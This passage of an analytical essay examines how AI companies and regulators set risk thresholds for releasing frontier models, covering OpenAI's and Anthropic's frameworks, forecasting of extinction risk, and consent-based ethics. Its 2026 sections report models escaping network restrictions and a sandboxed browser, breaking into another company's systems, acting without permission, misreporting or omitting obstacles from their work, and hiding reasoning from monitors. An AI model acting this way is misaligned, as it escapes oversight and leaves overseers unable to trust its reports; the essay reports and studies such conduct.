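If the loss is 20 times the gain, a *k* of 10 lowers p* from 4.8% to 0.5%. In Bostrom's simplest model, where the gain is 34 times the loss, the same *k* lowers it only from 97% to 77%. A strong bias towards safety therefore can't replace a decision about what counts as a gain and a loss.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that if a precaution transfers risk to other people, the regulator should subtract the added risk from the precaution's benefit. For AI, this again raises the issue of marginal risk, because if one company withholds a model, a less careful company might release something more dangerous.

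### Turning a limit on harm into a test for AI

Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. Besides the risk and capability thresholds described earlier, they include compute thresholds, which are set amounts of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies can easily measure and forecast this number, but it is a poor indicator of harm. A regulator should therefore use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide which ones are safe to release.

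Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm itself. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it sets capability thresholds without estimating risk, it may be strict about one danger and lax about another. A regulator that limits risk also doesn't have to prescribe particular safety measures, which could soon be out of date.

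Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold by building a risk model, a map of the steps from a capability to a harm. Suppose a terrorist group has to think of a biological attack, acquire a pathogen, grow enough of it, prepare it for use and release it, and its chances of completing these steps are 50%, 20%, 20%, 50% and 50%. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. If a company may raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, it must not release a model that raises the chance of acquiring the pathogen above 24%. The company can then look for a score on a test of biological knowledge that corresponds to this much help, and use that score as its capability threshold.

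The arithmetic is easy, but every input is a guess, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody has a good understanding of how the models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step, so that no single person produces the final number and it is harder for a company to choose convenient guesses.

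How strict a risk limit is also depends on whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American space regulators once had limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI company that set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten dangers would allow a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

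A risk estimate above the threshold might require the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release, rather than automatically block the release. Koessler and colleagues say regulators would ideally set the thresholds, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

The EU's AI Act sets no such number. Makers of systems it classes as high-risk must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and for general-purpose models with systemic risk the Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of harm. Neither provision specifies how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds could help meet the requirement for proportionate measures.

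Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed borrowing risk limits from other industries at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants warned that AI's risks are hard to estimate because the systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants agreed that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" involves value judgements, and the OECD's account adds that expressing the answer as a probability can hide those judgements.

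The reply about nuclear power is fair, but the industry also developed ways to check whether a plant met its limits. Engineers collected failure rates for individual components and traced how several failures could combine. HSE first estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a plant at about one in a million a year, then raised the estimate to between one in a million and one in 100,000 to allow for factors it could not quantify at the time. Operators also needed inspectors' consent to restart a reactor after its periodic shutdown.

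AI companies have borrowed less of this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the AI version of the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, for mostly defending a release by citing tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, not just because of test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may even undermine it.

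### Whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster must therefore be able to justify a probability to sceptics, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

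One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. This needs a reference class, a set of sufficiently similar past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from an accepted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

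That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

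When forecasters disagree about a risk, a good record on other questions doesn't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast events of every likelihood, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be confident that the better forecaster would score better. They disagree on only one event in a hundred, and luck on the others hides the difference.

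This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If someone gave each of 300 independent disasters a 1% chance and none happened, we would have good reason to think her estimates were too high, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. But nobody can collect 300 cases comparable to the arrival of superintelligence, so the objection still holds for extinction.

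One defender of forecasting answered that people who avoid numbers still make predictions. They call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent", and others understand such words very differently. Numbers also show how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while some news outlets were still publishing articles saying it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is a good reason to publish forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction. Those forecasters could draw on troop movements and earlier wars, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's nearer milestones and economic effects.

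Several readers raised the more damaging objection that uncertainty applies equally to permissive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They also favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but a government should want to know whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

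One view puts the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a principle about the legitimate use of state power, and consequence-based reasoning gives no such advantage to either side. British nuclear law instead puts the burden on the operator, who must satisfy inspectors that a plant's design is safe before getting a licence, because the plant imposes a risk on people who did not choose it. A large part of the dispute is therefore whether releasing a powerful AI system is more like publishing a book or starting a reactor, and better forecasts would not settle that question.

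Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom is the wrong number for choosing a policy. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. A government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, and a company deciding on a release needs to know the same about the release.

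Even so, a rough comparison with the British limits shows that the choice between a halt and precautions could depend on whose forecasts someone trusts. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median expert's 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is above the limit for the public. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An estimate would have to be under about 0.008% to fall below one in a million a year.

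*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that British regulators meant their three bands also to cover risks that nobody can quantify. For cheap precautions, a very rough estimate may be enough. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 million safety measure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in eight billion. People whose estimates differ a thousandfold could agree to pay for it if they believed it worked. They would have much more trouble agreeing on a ban, which could cost trillions of dollars and, if Bostrom is right about medicine, lead to many millions of deaths.

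## AI companies' frameworks and their release decisions in 2026

AI companies mostly write their own release rules, whereas British regulators set a numerical limit for nuclear operators. The companies' rules are in documents called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). OpenAI and Anthropic have both used capability thresholds to decide what a model may do and which safeguards it needs.

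### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks these areas because it believes each could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without people.

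Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. It treats the results as a lower bound, since users may find ways to get more out of the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials, if it is unsure. If a model reaches the High threshold, the group must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before recommending deployment. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 rule was to halt development until OpenAI had specified those safeguards.

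OpenAI does not attach a probability to "sufficiently minimize". The group bases its judgement on the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models, but not on benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that the general international standard for risk management covers opportunities as well as harms, while the safety standard defines risk only in terms of harm. OpenAI's framework is closer to the safety standard. It works like Britain's upper limit on nuclear risk, except that it doesn't set a numerical limit.

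OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet laws in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but doesn't state what level is acceptable. The document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values a death at about $20 million, twice the figure American agencies use, though the thresholds may reflect the laws more than OpenAI's values. Neither document has a separate rule for human extinction, so OpenAI could write both without deciding how much future generations matter.

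Anthropic's policy had a similar structure until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

### How much risk the companies say they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to tell whether a risk qualified. None published a probability or severity for the scenarios it had modelled.

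Stelling and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they will tolerate. A company that doesn't state this still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine the decision. A written tolerance also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

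The assessment measures what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, because AI risk management is new. Even so, the lack of a stated risk tolerance matters a great deal for an outcome-based defence of a threshold. Outsiders could use a stated tolerance to estimate how a company weighs the loss from a catastrophe against the gain from a release, but without one they can't tell whether it has compared them at all.

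### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the old version set out capability levels, the safeguards each level required, and a commitment to pause. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

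Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of competitors. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, it said, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

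OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed for a similar argument. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

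### "If we hold back, someone less careful will go ahead"

This argument can mean that a rival will release its model regardless of what a company does, or that the rival will release because the company held back. Suppose a careful company's model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 6%. If the rival will release in any case, holding back still removes the careful company's 2%. If the rival will release only when the careful company holds back, and then with probability *q*, holding back replaces a risk of 2% with one of 6% × *q*, which is lower only if *q* is below one in three. Kaplan's remark that competitors are blazing ahead supports the first claim. To show that a pause would increase the risk, Anthropic needs something like the second claim, or its further claim about losing the ability to do safety research.

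Even when the first claim is true, many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose ten companies have models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. The first release makes the world 10% better, and each further release adds 1% of the original value, because the models do much the same things.

| Companies that release | Chance of catastrophe | Value if all goes well | Expected value |
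|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 16.6% | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.19 | 0.97 |

If the other nine release, the tenth adds only 1.7 percentage points to the risk. This is true of each of the ten, but together they create an 18.3% risk and leave the world worse off in expectation than if none had released.

A company can reasonably consider marginal risk if it compares the risk its release adds with the benefit it adds. The tenth company would then hold back, since its release lowers the expected value from 0.98 to 0.97. It goes wrong if it compares its marginal risk with the benefits of AI as a whole, or with its own sales, many of which it takes from the other nine. Company documents make it easy to use the benefits of AI as a whole. OpenAI's framework, for example, refers to the "significant benefits" of highly capable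 AI systems in general, but a company that releases the tenth similar model can't claim all of those.

### The defence, the critics and the value of a pledge

Anthropic can answer that it contributes more than a tenth version of the same product. Suppose that working on frontier models lets it do safety research that the other nine companies use, and that without this research each company's risk would rise from 2% to 2.5%. If Anthropic dropped out, the total risk would then rise from 18.3% to 20.4%. Its research would have to cut each rival's risk by only about a tenth to make up for the risk of its own release. A reduction of that size is plausible, so one can't dismiss the defence just because it suits the company.

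This argument suits the company, though, and every developer can make it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the industry. If a rival releases a model at a 6% risk, a company that only has to be more careful than the rival can release one at 5.9%, and the next company can use that release to justify its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on what "meaningfully" means.

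Other critics were angrier about the broken promise. One recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment from an AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

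Even people who don't value promises for their own sake can share the worry, because a pledge can affect what other companies do. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy said that its approach to governing risk should be "exportable". In the example, the risk rises to 20.4% if Anthropic drops out and nobody follows. But if its pledge had a chance *x* of persuading the other nine to stop too, the risk would be 20.4% × (1 − *x*), which is below 18.3% once *x* exceeds about one in ten. (This leaves out the benefits lost if everyone stopped.) A company that judges each release separately may miss this effect, because most of a pledge's influence comes before the company has to give something up to keep it.

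For the same reason, a company that reasons this way will find it hard to make a believable pledge. Breaking the pledge may well have the better expected outcome later, and rivals who foresee this have no reason to rely on it. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and dropped the commitment less than two and a half years later. Laws could help, but only if the penalties are large enough. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, which is little to a company that expects to earn billions from a release. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

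A company could instead promise to pause if its competitors do. This would put it at little disadvantage if they refuse, but one company still has to act first. Anthropic's new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which was still in version 3.4, dated July 2026.

There is little evidence that other companies would have followed Anthropic into a pause. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports paralleled ones in Anthropic's policy, but a company gives up much less by copying a report than by copying a pause. However, OpenAI did stop some of its own work in 2026, although its competitors hadn't agreed to do the same. It paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI halted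 training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. These pauses show that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could withstand a pause of a year.

### GPT-6 Astra: a release above the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

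A model is Critical under this rule if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath.

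OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", in the words of its framework. It restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automatic filters, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task.

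The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave without being asked was mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at hiding incriminating reasoning from monitoring systems, at least when testers pushed it to evade them.

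So the threshold triggered stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then judged for itself when they were strong enough. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, OpenAI had already warned about Astra and was still promising to revise the framework. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards must achieve, such as preventing malicious users from developing attacks on critical systems, but it doesn't give the chance of failure that OpenAI would accept.

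Benefits influenced the decision, though OpenAI published no estimate of them. It said that it wanted the benefits of AI to be "broadly accessible" and that helping defenders find flaws was central to its approach to safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In August OpenAI had estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI evidently thought the extra safety was worth these drawbacks, but nobody outside the company can work out the ratio of loss to gain that would justify its choice.

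The restrictions also make the decision easier to justify by its expected outcomes than a simple choice between releasing the model and withholding it. The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the expected harm depends heavily on who has it. By giving the advanced functions to selected testers and a weaker version to everyone else, OpenAI could keep many of the benefits at a lower risk. It later released GPT-6 Cyber. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model for authorised research on software flaws and to keep to the targets a researcher is allowed to attack.

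OpenAI's stated mission in these documents is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". This rules out counting only the company's shareholders, but leaves open what counts as a benefit and whether "humanity" includes people not yet born. Both Häggström and a supporter of Bostrom's early launch could endorse the mission.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI shelved

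On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

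The model fell short on alignment, which the framework treats as a safeguard, so that bar wasn't one of the framework's capability thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a capable model is safe enough by showing, for example, that it follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. OpenAI had less evidence for such an argument with GPT-6.1 Astra, whatever the model's capabilities. In the published remarks, Jain doesn't say what score would have been good enough.

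Jain said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off", and Mint describes the one in this case. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. OpenAI therefore considered at least one benefit. Nothing she said shows whether she objects to deception because it leads to harm or because it is wrong in itself, and the decision didn't require her to choose.

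The break-even formula helps explain why. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI would train the underlying model further for use in later versions. Shelving the release therefore gave up only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and only until a better version was ready. If the loss is twenty times the gain, the break-even probability is one in 21, but if the gain is a hundredth as large, it falls to about one in 2,000. People with very different values could agree to wait when waiting gives up so little, but they would find it harder to agree to shelve a model that could cure otherwise incurable diseases.

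OpenAI soon had another model to release, GPT-6.2 Astra. In statements Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and says it is the first released to outsiders at OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

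GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, had failed partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect of such reporting, though it may still have been clearly better than GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the existing one or OpenAI relaxed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, according to the paper. The company says these new requirements slow its releases but give it greater confidence.

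In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision to shelve the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. Better risk estimates would not fully answer this objection, because even if OpenAI knew the exact chance of catastrophe, it would still be choosing how much risk to impose on people who have no say in its decisions.

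## The call to ban superintelligence until there is consensus and public consent

Some critics would take the biggest of these decisions away from companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute is a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark, the physicist who defined the Compton constant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Statement came out on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

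Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes an unusually mixed list of signatories. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

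Of the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus concerns outcomes and public buy-in concerns who may decide. Suppose every scientist put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and expected enormous benefits. An outcome-based threshold would allow the project, but the Statement would still forbid it if the public refused. Supporters tend to stress one condition or the other. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures, a description that leaves out public buy-in. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. He says the institute did ask, though its poll covered only Americans.

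*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a more recent US bill, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The permanent ban would give up all the benefits of superintelligence, which the Statement's conditional ban might only postpone. Someone who judges by outcomes and thinks the technology could eventually be safe therefore has a reason to prefer the Statement.

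### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, published a plan for implementing the prohibition, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

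The upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to identify models for closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but they choose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

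To check compliance, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards and allow groups of more than 16 H100s (a common type of AI chip), or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which would let developers build more capable models within the same limit. Nearly every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

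The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up useful AI and would create some openings for authoritarian control, but they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison shows that governments treat AI more leniently than other dangers, but not that the expected harm of going ahead exceeds the expected benefit. Under Bostrom's first timing model, launching at a 10% risk would usually be the better choice. One can reject that conclusion by giving weight to future generations, or by objecting to imposing such a risk on people at all.

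### Staking other people's lives

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. The driver at least asks the passenger first, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives an AI release might endanger.

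A passenger who cared only about outcomes would also refuse the jump, because it is a bad bet. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* gives an example in which the outcome may be good but consent is missing. Someone grabs a short-sighted person in a dark alley, drugs him and corrects his eyesight with laser surgery. Even if the operation succeeds, the victim has a grievance, because the attacker took away his ability to choose. On this view, the expected benefits of an AI system can't by themselves entitle a company to risk the lives of people who haven't agreed.

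The essay extends the argument to AI that works as its makers intend, because such a system could impose their values on everyone else. In its thought experiment, each person on Earth in turn hears what the system will do and may shoot whoever is about to switch it on. The essay's guess is that the launcher would be dead before the hundredth person's turn. This may be right, but the test gives a veto to the most hostile person in the queue, and few large changes would pass it. One reader replied that industrialisation would also be wrong by the basic argument, although technological progress has greatly improved people's lives. The reader had set aside the danger of AI escaping control, so the reply answers the objection to unwanted change better than the objection to a risk of death.

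Häggström takes a related problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. Giving the same right to everyone affected by a large engineering project would in effect forbid such projects, and Häggström thinks technological progress would stop. But Hansson considers it wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea doesn't fit, and asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote this in August 2025, he saw neither such elections nor such an electorate.

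A limited right could also replace the veto. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, so a right against all such risks would forbid driving. A right against risks above some level, such as Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, would allow driving but forbid a 10% chance of extinction, however large the benefits. This would set a deployment threshold without weighing benefits against harms. But the idea of a right doesn't determine the level, and a regulator who chose the level with the best results would again be judging by outcomes.

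### Contractualism and a 5% risk of death

Under contractualism, whose best-known version comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. This standard avoids both individual vetoes and majority votes. Roughly, someone has a complaint against a policy if it leaves her worse off than an alternative would. The policy is wrong if her complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint against the alternative. Complaints from different people don't add up, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death. The principle behind the policy must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, but nobody has to actually agree to it.

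Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's complaints against a risky policy. Some assess them ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and others ex post, by how people may actually end up.

Suppose an AI system would give everyone 80 more years of life instead of 40, but with a 5% risk of immediate death. Ex ante, releasing it gives each person an expected 0.95 × 80 = 76 years, 36 more than without it. Someone who is content with 40 years gains nothing from the release and has a 5% chance of losing those years, an expected loss of two years. Her complaint is much weaker than that of someone who wants the extra years and would lose an expected 36 if the company withheld the system, so the ex ante version permits the release.

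The ex post verdict depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose it affects each person independently, like a drug's side effect. Everyone then knows in advance that about 400 million of the world's eight billion people will die, but nobody knows who they will be. Each of the dead loses 40 years. If the company withholds the system, the people who would have survived also miss out on 40 years, but they still live out their ordinary lives. Many contractualists give more weight to the complaint of whoever ends up worse off, so they would reject the release.

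A misaligned superintelligence might instead kill either everyone or no one. If the chance that everyone dies is 5%, it is no longer certain that anyone will have a complaint against release. A company deciding beforehand must therefore discount each possible complaint by its probability. Without the discount, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a bystander would be enough to forbid curing someone's migraine. With it, the complaint against release is 5% of 40 years, or two years, and the complaint against withholding is 95% of 40 years, or 38 years. The ex post version now also permits release, by the same 36-year margin as the ex ante version.

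So under ex post contractualism, the certain death of 5% of humanity is more objectionable than a 5% chance of extinction. Anyone who cares about later generations should consider the extinction risk worse, as Bostrom's reader argued. Contractualists can't easily fix this by appealing to future people, since people who never exist have no complaints.

The ex ante version has a different weakness. Critics question why the permissibility of a release can depend on whether its victims can be identified in advance. Suppose a genetic test could identify the 400 million people whom the system would kill. They would face certain death instead of a 5% risk, and their complaints would count heavily against the release. Without the test, the release is permissible even though the same people die.

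Both calculations count only years of life. A contractualist can say that a person also has a complaint when someone stakes her life without asking her, even if the bet is in her favour. That would strengthen the case against release, but the contractualist would then need a way to compare this complaint with the years that other people would lose.

### Counting consent among the outcomes

A consequentialist can reply that delay also lets people die without their consent. As Bostrom stresses, people die every day without superintelligence, and nobody would ask them before extending a ban. Defenders of consent can answer that withholding a treatment is different from forcing it on someone. But a ban also stops people who want to take the risk. A dying patient might accept a 5% chance of immediate death, but deploying superintelligence would expose everyone else to that risk too, so both deploying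 it and banning it override somebody's wishes.

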